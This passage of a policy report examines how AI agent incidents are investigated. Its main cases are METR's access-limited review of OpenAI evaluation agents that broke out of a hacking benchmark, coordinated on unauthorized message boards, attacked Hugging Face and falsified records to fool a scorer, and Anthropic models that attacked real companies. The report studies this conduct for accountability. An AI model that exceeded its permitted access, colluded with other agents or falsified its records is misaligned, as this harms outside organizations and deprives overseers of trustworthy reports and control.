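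The access term is the weakest because it relies on a promise, whereas the NTSB can use a subpoena. A developer that expects a damaging report might prefer to break the contract and pay compensation. The lead should therefore have the right to publish a list of what each party refused to provide, so that customers and regulators can at least see the refusals.

Getting everyone to sign is also difficult. A developer could include the agreement in its standard terms for operators, who could require their suppliers to accept it too. In the freight example, that would bind the AI company, the freight company and the connector's maker, but not the warehouse, which had no contract with the AI company or the connector's maker and had never expected to deal with an agent. The lead would have to invite the warehouse after the incident, and should offer it the same access to the evidence as the other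 parties, free of charge and without asking it to give up any claim for its losses.

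## Giving outside investigators access to an AI company

OpenAI had signed no such agreement before July 2026, so outsiders could see its evidence only with its permission. According to Forlini, it asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack. The terms it offered determined much of what they could find out.

### The terms at OpenAI

The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI made its role public. Three people started work on OpenAI's premises that evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They expected to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six. METR agreed to answer seven questions:

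1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order did they happen?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

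OpenAI set the investigation period, which ran from 26 June, when by its account an agent first took administrator control of the package server, to 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face stopped. But nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This is why some critics refer to an 18-day investigation period and others to a single week.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. How fast it could use them also mattered. If the 1,300 or so transcripts averaged five million tokens, an AI model would need about two hours and 40 minutes to read them all once at OpenAI's original limit of 40 million tokens a minute. METR ran 12 such searches, which would have taken more than a day at that rate. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the limit tenfold.

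The outside investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states at the top of the report that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, but the assurance comes from METR rather than OpenAI.

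### What the investigation left out

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published a post on how outsiders could investigate incidents like this one. Six of the seven questions resemble ones in that post, and OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. The agreement left out three other topics from the post, along with much else. The main exclusions were:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
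- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- the events in training from May, and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how OpenAI investigated and responded

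This selection tilts the report slightly in OpenAI's favour, whether or not anyone intended it to. METR found that the many impossible tasks in a benchmark other people had built contributed to the behaviour, but it could not examine whether OpenAI's training did too. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but METR could not follow this up.

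The question of a broader pattern soon proved important. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. METR could do little more than record this in a footnote. The agents' posts on the German wiki came to light in early September, shortly after the report came out.

### How the findings changed between visits

| Visit | Main data | What METR knew afterwards |
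|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries, then about 200 more transcripts. The full set of 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day. | Too little for confident conclusions, because METR could not tell how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and entries, with time to decode files and trace messages | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
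| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had | How the agents' large group projects developed, and that agents had falsified some of their records |

On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to continue without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting everything METR had listed would have taken much longer. When tests showed that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI assembled the broader data set.

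If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have had no firm conclusions. A report based on the first two visits would have missed the falsified records, which affect how far anyone can trust the transcripts. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the work continue, because it could have published the weaker report and still said that it had let outsiders in. But the stronger report depended on OpenAI's goodwill and on METR's ability to show that the data was incomplete.

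OpenAI also commented on the drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. METR made corrections in response and changed the drafts' structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

### The case against the arrangement

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its researchers knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. METR writes that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

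Critics in Congress objected mainly to the scope and to OpenAI's control over it. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the records. He pointed out that the investigators could not study the message boards in May or the takeover of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Senator Richard Blumenthal made a similar complaint in a letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Citing *The New York Times*, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data covering only one week.

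OpenAI's control extends beyond a single report because it can decline to invite METR next time. METR doesn't need OpenAI's money, since in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months, but it does need access. An investigator in that position may soften its report without being asked, and readers can't tell which sentences were softened. The company can still tell the public that it had an independent investigation. An airline under investigation by the NTSB can comment on the facts, but it cannot redact the final report or choose another investigator for its next crash.

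METR argues that the terms were worth accepting because outsiders are most useful early on, while the company is still working out what happened. It thanked OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. In August, the only realistic alternative was probably a report by OpenAI alone. METR also contradicted the explanation both companies first gave for the attack, so the terms did not limit it to repeating OpenAI's account.

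On balance, METR was right to accept, but calling the result an excellent precedent goes too far. It also shows the next company that it can get away with a two-day plan, dates it chooses itself and a broad right to redact.

### Which findings the limits affect

These objections mostly don't weaken the findings about what the agents did, such as how many joined the attack. METR could check those findings by comparing the messages with the transcripts, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. METR's count of 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls is best treated as a minimum, because its search missed some known cases.

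An AI model did most of the searching, which already weakened findings that something was rare or absent, such as attempts to hide from people. The agreed dates weaken these findings further, because METR's data stops on 13 July, before the agents gained the access that would have made it easiest to destroy evidence. OpenAI's own search for severe deception was still going on. METR also reported no major targets other than OpenAI on the way to Hugging Face, but its researchers had read that analysis only quickly.

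Some public accounts err in the other direction. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* says the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's staff. But in the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to alter their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer. There is no strong evidence either way on whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI's staff.

Readers should not treat METR's silence about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings as approval, because the subject was outside its remit.

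METR's concern about discouraging other companies probably affected the report's wording more than its numbers. The report's counts and quoted passages therefore deserve more weight than its tone, and its praise for OpenAI's cooperation deserves the least.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's incidents led to a second agreement, on better terms. Anthropic published the plan for an outside review on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and announced in September that it had signed the agreement.

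| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Records | Transcripts from a period that OpenAI chose | "Wide-ranging access", including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | METR interviewed nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Raw evidence made public | 30 passages of reasoning | The transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic released itself |
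| METR's report | Published 28 days after the agreement | None on METR's publications list by 23 November |

The extra time is more generous still because METR has far less to read. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and none of the agents worked together. People could read these transcripts closely instead of leaving most of the work to an AI model. Anthropic also intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

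Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, so the arrangement helped before the investigation had begun. A company that has to hand over its records has a good reason to check them again.

Anthropic's summary of the terms does not cover who can redact the report or when METR will publish it. These points matter as much as the length of the visit. METR has not published the report yet, but that is not yet a bad sign, since the eight weeks would have ended only in November and METR may need more time. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report in October and November, but those are separate work.

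The second agreement somewhat supports METR's argument about precedent, because Anthropic followed OpenAI and offered more. But Congress was also pressuring Anthropic by then, so METR's restraint in August may have had little influence on the agreement.

### Better terms by contract

A company has less room to bargain if it agrees to the terms before an incident. The draft agreement in the previous section would already let the lead investigator search original records and publish a list of refusals. The OpenAI case suggests adding some terms for any outside team that a company invites in.

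The investigator should be able to extend the period under investigation when evidence points to relevant events outside it. The company should correct factual errors in the report and mark secrets, but not change the emphasis or tone. If it dislikes the wording, it can publish a reply. Redactions should be limited to agreed categories, such as passwords, personal data and training methods, and the investigator should always be allowed to say what kind of information is missing and whether it matters.

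The contract should also guarantee the investigator enough computing power, because having to request a higher limit halfway through a short visit wastes time. It should let the investigator analyse the records with a model that was not involved in the incident, running on the company's machines if necessary.

A contract still depends on the company's consent, and a company that expects the worst findings has the most reason not to sign.

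### Security firms and auditors

After a serious breach, a company's lawyers often hire a security firm such as CrowdStrike. The firm usually gets direct access to the affected systems, which METR lacked. It finds out how the intruder got in, removes the intruder and checks that the removal worked. But the firm works for the company, and legal privilege may keep its report confidential, so the company can become safer without anyone else learning what went wrong. A safety investigator should still ask for the logs and disk copies that the firm collected.

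An audit compares a company's controls with a standard, usually on a schedule and whether or not anything has gone wrong, while an incident investigation starts with one event and works back to its causes. In the freight example, an auditor would check whether the company stops its agents from using passwords it never gave them. An investigator would need the transcript, the email and the warehouse's logs to find out why this agent used this password.

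A company can pass an audit and still have an incident, because the auditor may confirm that an alarm works without learning that staff tend to dismiss it. An investigation can also miss problems, because it may not examine controls that played no part in the event. In October, METR published the results of three weeks of tests on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The tests found several new weaknesses. They were closer to an audit than to the August investigation, and they covered part of what that investigation's terms had excluded, but they could not show what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

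On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. Neither deadline gives auditors the right to investigate an incident.

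Some legislators want to make audits compulsory. Blumenthal argues that the July case shows the need for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits. California's legislature has advanced SB 813, a bill for a system of independent verification organizations (CSIS, *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*). Compulsory audits would stop a company from refusing all outside scrutiny. They would help investigators most if the law also required companies to keep transcripts and open them to an investigator after a serious incident.

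### Demands from Congress

On 10 August, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking them to release their logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August. It referred Casar to its Black Hat talk, its own report, METR's report, and the technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, but did not release the logs.

On 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient and listed what it had left out. OpenAI had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether it had told any government agency about the incident, or what had happened to the data and credentials the agents took. It had not addressed reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. It had also withheld the exact instructions given to the agents, which METR had described but not published. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

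Anthropic had also kept its logs private and had not fully answered most of the questions, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). One question was how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year.

Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal asked whether it had denied METR and Redwood Research any information they requested, whether it had given them data about the German wiki, and when its board's safety committee learned of the breaches. He wanted answers by 24 September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry through the Senate subcommittee he chairs. He asked for answers to 16 questions and a wide range of internal documents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after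 detecting rogue behaviour, and complained that it had redacted important details from its report, as Deccan Chronicle also reported.

These letters request much of what METR's terms excluded, and the questions about monitoring and government contacts need no special expertise to answer. But a letter from a member of Congress has no legal force. Hawley's inquiry could be stronger because Senate committees and subcommittees can issue subpoenas.

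Releasing all the logs, as Casar asked, would be a mistake because they are likely to contain stolen credentials, private code and working attack methods, some of which belong to the affected organizations. Investigators could instead examine the full logs in private and publish the relevant extracts.

Politicians who lack the evidence can also get the facts wrong. Casar wrote that OpenAI allowed its evaluations to continue after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI did continue them after the June warning, but it interrupted them after the July warning and restarted them on 7 July. METR's president, Chris Painter, did give the Senate written testimony on the incident on 30 September.

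### A public investigation board

In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body as a more lasting solution. Modelled on the NTSB, it could compel documents and testimony and examine the AI systems involved. According to Common Dreams, their main argument is that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

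Their proposal also addresses some of the companies' likely objections. The board could open an investigation only after a clear trigger and would have to limit it to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several technical investigations at once. The board could bring in outside experts such as METR.

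This would solve the main problem with the August investigation, because the board could choose its own dates and questions and would not need an invitation to the next case. METR could also write more freely if its access came from the board.

Even with legal power, the investigators would still have had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, and a company that receives a subpoena may hand over only what the subpoena covers. OpenAI's staff volunteered explanations and built new datasets within days, and a board would want to keep that kind of cooperation. It could start with voluntary requests and use a subpoena when a company refuses or stalls. It would also need its own technical staff, or it would have to rely on the companies to explain their evidence.

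Future models may make the evidence harder to read. Senator Blumenthal's office noted in its letter that OpenAI itself described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "less monitorable". Safety researchers, including some who worked on the Hugging Face case, have warned that technical changes in the model could make a similar investigation harder. A subpoena can only produce records that exist, so a law that creates a board should also require developers to keep records that let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, even if its reasoning is unreadable.

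## Establishing why the agent acted as it did

Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not explain them. If investigators stop at the last thing the agent did or the last safeguard that failed, fixing that one step can leave the rest of the problem in place. In early July, OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to take control of the package server. But the agents still had tasks they could not solve and still shared a server, and they soon found another way out. To establish the cause, investigators have to explain why the agents were looking for a way out and why the people who noticed did not stop them.

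### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. These errors are the most direct cause of harm, but system and contextual factors lead to them. In the freight example, the agent's assumption that it could use the password would be a cognitive error. The shortened email would be a contextual factor, and training that rewarded the model for using any password it found would be a system factor.

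These categories have no obvious place for a manager's decision. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), an older aviation method that Ezell and colleagues cite as an example, does have one. It has four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, unsafe supervision, and the practices of the whole organization. The table combines the two schemes and applies them to the July intrusion, using facts from OpenAI and METR.

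| Factor | Kind | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Contextual | No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. | Agents with solvable tasks would mostly have stayed out of the attack. |
| Persistence | System | Cheating rose during training runs behind the research model, and training sometimes rewarded it. | This training caused the July behaviour. |
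| Messages from other agents | Contextual | Of the 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% quickly joined the attack. | Few would have attacked Hugging Face alone. |
| False belief about scoring | Cognitive | Agents thought a scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI was not using one that did. | They would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known. |
| Shared credential | Contextual and organizational | Agents used it to build the first message board and to take over the server in June. | It still mattered in July. |
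| Letting the evaluation continue | Supervision | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. | Stopping would have prevented the break-in. |

By the figures for impossible tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they could reason for longer, and agents probably reason longest on the hardest tasks. To separate the two effects, an investigator would have to give agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same limits.

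The evidence on persistence includes cases where training rewarded the wrong thing. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. That makes a link between these rewards and the agent's behavior in July plausible, but nobody has compared the model with a version trained without them.

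Agents' stated reasons are not enough to determine how much other agents' messages mattered. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting the scorer's code or information about it, 25 as following an assignment and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. Even an agent that joined for its own reasons may have relied on the board for stolen credentials and working attack methods.

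The agents' false belief about scoring is perhaps the most surprising cause. Within hours of setting up the main board, they worked out how to calculate the "flag", the secret text that proved they had solved a task. METR believes they could have submitted it and received full marks. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any method except the intended one, and a published paper about the test led them to expect a check. The rule was meant to prevent cheating, but it probably gave them a reason to look for the scorer.

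Agents built a new message board even after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential, which accidentally tested whether they needed the credential to do so. The credential may still have contributed indirectly, because the research model had trained while an earlier board existed and could have learned to look for another.

OpenAI's report does not explain the advice of 27 June, but the company's later changes suggest a possible reason. It now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also plans to clarify who can make that decision. In June, the default may have been to let a run continue unless staff had a strong reason to stop it.

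### Repeat-run experiments

An investigator can test a suspected cause by restarting the agent from the same point, changing one condition and comparing how often the behaviour recurs. In the freight example, the investigator could restart the agent just after it opens the old email and restore the missing text in half of the runs. If the agent logs in to the warehouse in 70 of 100 runs with the shortened email and in 10 of 100 with the full one, the missing text made a large difference. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the agent sometimes uses the password even with the full email.

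For three of its four incidents, Anthropic's researchers cut each transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen and let the model continue. In some runs, another model simulated the replies from outside systems. The table gives results for Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package.

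| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target's system stating that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
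| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the target was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | 0% |

The two incidents look alike but seem to have had different causes. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so more proof made no difference. It went ahead because it assumed it had permission, and it mostly stopped when that assumption became hard to maintain.

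Mythos 5 had written that everything around it was simulated. When given stronger evidence against this, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it attacked just as often. It stopped only when told outright that the target was real, and even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. Its stated belief therefore explains its attacks only partly, at best.

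Anthropic also tested a reminder to stay within the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model's recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction, so a warning at the start of a long task may have little effect by the end.

Reruns can also show that an outcome was unusual. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, which Anthropic described in July as a hopeful sign. When researchers restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop may have been lucky. However, if the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

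### Simulated replicas and production settings

In a separate experiment, Anthropic built a simulated internet and gave models a new hacking exercise with no permitted solution, rather than restarting the original runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

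With 150 runs, the 82% rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 87%. The test's design is a bigger source of uncertainty than sample size. Another AI model ran each simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rate would probably be lower in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 also correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The result shows that Mythos 5 readily does harm under these conditions, but it does not mean that the original incident had an 82% chance of happening.

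To test the effect of the setup, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the simpler instructions it uses to test research models with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold under the customer settings. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the number of runs or name the model. One passage of its report attributes the drop to the settings used in ChatGPT, and another to those in Codex, its coding product.

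The finding is good evidence that the setup matters, but the instructions and the software changed at the same time, so it cannot show which made the difference. Even a 100-fold drop might not be enough at the scale of the July tests. If the rate fell from 20% to 0.2%, 20 of every 10,000 agents would still attack something, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

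### What repeat runs can prove

A repeat run can show that a condition changes what a model tends to do, but it cannot prove that the condition caused the original event, which happened only once. A restarted agent also inherits everything it did before the restart point, so some of its later misconduct may be a continuation of earlier misconduct. Anthropic used AI graders to classify the results and trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which seems right because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

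A group of agents is much harder to rerun than a single agent. Investigators could restart one July agent with a saved copy of the message board, then remove the other agents' messages to see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. But about 1,200 agents wrote the board, and one different message early on could have changed everything after it. Investigators would have to run the whole group many times to learn how often such a group would form, which would be very expensive and somewhat dangerous.

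### When the model is locked away

METR could not do any of this with the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July, four days before the two organizations reached an agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have access to training data as well as the models in future cases.

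Tests on other models can provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible task and a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is the best experimental evidence that learning to cheat in training can lead to an attack like the one in July, but OpenAI's model had different training and may have behaved differently.

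OpenAI had good reasons to lock the model away. Agents had just taken over one of its research clusters, a model that had already broken out of one test environment might break out of another, and a thief could steal any working copy. These reasons were strongest in the first few days, while OpenAI was still finding out how far the agents had got, and weakened as it rebuilt its systems. But investigators still needed to understand the model. OpenAI found that some of its other models had also learned in training to leave each other messages, so what investigators learned from this one could help with those too.

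Supervised access would be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI could keep one encrypted copy of the model and run it only for approved experiments, on machines with no connection to any other network. The outside investigators would choose the conditions and receive the complete results, while OpenAI's staff would operate the model and could stop it at any time. The agent could reach only replicas, including replicas of the package server and Hugging Face. These could have deliberately simple flaws, as Anthropic's did, because the aim is to measure the model's willingness to attack rather than its skill.

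OpenAI already has rules for restoring models case by case, with restricted environments, monitoring and review, so this would not need an entirely new process. The main weakness is that the model might realize the replicas are fake. Investigators could check for this by varying how realistic the replicas are. They should also agree in advance on when OpenAI will delete the working copy.

### Setup error or misalignment

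In its first report, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developer did not want. The distinction matters because a company can close an internet connection in an afternoon, but may have to retrain a model to change its behaviour.

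The evidence for a setup error is strong. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. The models used basic techniques and kept working on their assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own. In OpenAI's case, the impossible tasks and the large drop under production settings also suggest that the setup played a major part.

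The case for misalignment rests on what the models did with the information they had. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions, one at a time, and they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% that way. It could recognize the evidence but explained it away while pursuing its task. A mistaken internet connection also can't explain what happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw, and one of them wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

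Anthropic's own experiments show how both sides can be right, since both the model and the setup affected the results. In the same simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did serious harm in 82% of runs and Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, in 12%. Opus 4.7 went ahead in 69% of reruns with its original instructions and in none with a clear prohibition. The original break-ins required both an open connection and a model that would use it.

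Anthropic came to accept this view. By 31 August it blamed both its operational security and the models' alignment. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now describes the configuration error as the immediate cause and says it exposed a second failure, this one in the model.

A decision by Anthropic was also among the causes of that second failure. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not complete a task, and one without them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Researchers later took a copy from midway through training and gave it a broader set of such exercises. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale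 of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake, but it has not found a single root cause for the behaviour. In HFACS terms, the choice between the two versions was an organizational cause. Investigators would have missed this cause if they had stopped at "misalignment", and the model's part in the break-ins if they had stopped at "setup error".

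## Writing interim and final reports

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed within weeks of its first report, and other investigators should expect theirs to change too. Waiting until they are sure of the causes leaves other organizations without useful facts for months, but if they publish early, they will have to correct some of what they wrote. They should publish established facts first and causes later, and make every correction easy to see.

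Companies already write similar reports, called postmortems, after computer breaches. A good postmortem includes a dated timeline, the scope of the harm, the contributing causes, and corrective actions with someone responsible for each. It describes staff decisions without blaming individuals, because people who expect blame are less likely to admit what they did.

### The Okta breach of 2023

Okta sells software that companies use to manage their employees' logins. In September 2023, an intruder got into the system where Okta's customers upload files for technical support. Some of these files were browser recordings that contained session tokens, which let anyone who holds them act as a user who is already logged in. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), reported that the intruder had accessed files from 134 customers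 and taken over sessions at five of them.

Okta's customers noticed the incident before Okta did. At 1Password, which makes a password manager, an IT employee received an email about a list of administrators that the employee had not requested. The security company BeyondTrust caught an intruder within 30 minutes of uploading a file to Okta. The table compares Okta's account with those of BeyondTrust (2023), Cloudflare (2023) and 1Password (Canahuati, 2023, *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*).

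| Date in 2023 | Okta's account | Customers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 1Password reports suspicious activity. Okta suspects malware or phishing at 1Password. | 1Password detects and stops the activity |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust reports suspicious activity | BeyondTrust stops an attack and warns Okta |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust supplies the intruder's network address | BeyondTrust finds discrepancies in logs from Okta and repeats its warning |
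| 17 October | Okta disables the account the intruder was using | |
| 18 October | Okta finds that its logs are missing the intruder's final hours | Cloudflare detects an intruder using a token stolen from Okta |
| 19 October | Okta finds more stolen files and alerts customers | BeyondTrust learns that Okta had a breach |
| 20 October | Okta publishes its first notice | BeyondTrust publishes its own account |
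| 3 November | Okta publishes the root cause | |

The two companies' dates match, but their accounts give different impressions. Okta's timeline records several meetings with BeyondTrust in early October, while BeyondTrust's shows that Okta did not acknowledge a breach until 19 October, 17 days after the first warning.

For 14 days, Okta searched its logs for files opened through support cases, but the intruder had opened files through a separate tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. Because of the same gap, Okta's logs seemed to show that nobody had opened 1Password's file before the attack. 1Password's internal *Security Incident report* (2023) relied on those logs, so its leading theory was malware on the employee's laptop, which was wrong.

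The missing hours probably also explain why the intruder could attack Cloudflare a day after losing access to Okta. On 17 October Okta cancelled the tokens in the stolen files it knew about, but it did not find the other stolen files until 19 October.

In its first notice, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), Okta said it had notified every affected customer. According to the security firm Duo, Okta's staff recreated the intruder's reports after publishing the root cause and noticed that one file the intruder had downloaded was larger than their own copy. The larger file listed the users of the support system. On 29 November, Okta announced that the intruder had taken the names and email addresses of nearly all of them (Krebs on Security, 2023).

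That was 40 days after the first notice. Okta was right to recheck its work, but it should have done so before telling customers they were unaffected. An early report should mark its scope as provisional and explain how the investigators measured it.

Each revised figure also needs its own date. Okta's timeline lists the total of 134 customers under 17 October, although Okta found more stolen files two days later. Those files may have come from the same customers, or Okta may have entered its final total under the earlier date.

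The corrective actions are the weakest part of Okta's report. It lists four, all marked complete, without naming anyone responsible for them. One was a security feature that customers could enable themselves. None dealt with how Okta handles breach warnings from customers, even though three customers had warned it before it found the intruder.

Okta did not name the employee whose personal Google account probably exposed the password, but TechRadar still blamed that person in an article headlined *Okta says a single employee using a personal device and email account*. Okta could have made this less likely by opening its report with the weakness it fixed, which was that its laptops let staff save company passwords to personal accounts.

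AISI's report on its own agents handles blame better. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The report also lists what limited the damage. For example, a member of the public suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it on an isolated system. Such details show which defences worked and how easily they could have failed.

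### Existing templates

A standard template makes it harder to leave out an awkward fact. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) developed the OECD's version from 88 possible fields in four existing systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 more.

Only seven of the OECD's 29 fields are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report could therefore meet the requirements without giving the date, the AI system's name or the company that built it. That is sensible for a form open to the public, but a developer reporting on its own agent should know all three. The OECD allows other bodies to make more fields mandatory.

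The European Commission has drafted a form for high-risk systems, but the developer of a general-purpose model would follow the EU's code of practice. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Reports under the code include a root cause analysis, although Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025, when the code was still a draft, that the EU had not explained how to do one.

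Pustozerova and colleagues designed their own 17-item list for attacks on agents, but suggest that it could also be used to describe agents that cause incidents.

| Field | OECD framework | EU code of practice | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Optional | Yes | Not listed |
| Harm | Type and severity mandatory, amount optional | Yes | Not listed |
| Model | Name and version optional | Yes | No separate item, though tools need versions |
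| Instructions and reasoning | No separate field | Through the chain of events | Full messages and reasoning |
| Permissions and tools | No separate field | Through the chain of events | Tools available and used, identity, access tokens |
| Autonomy | Maximum level, optional | Through the chain of events | Level allowed and level exercised |
| Links among agents | Optional box with a short explanation | Through the chain of events | Planned and actual structure, protocols, messages |
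| Cause | The AI system's role, mandatory | Root cause, which can follow later | Who or what started the task |

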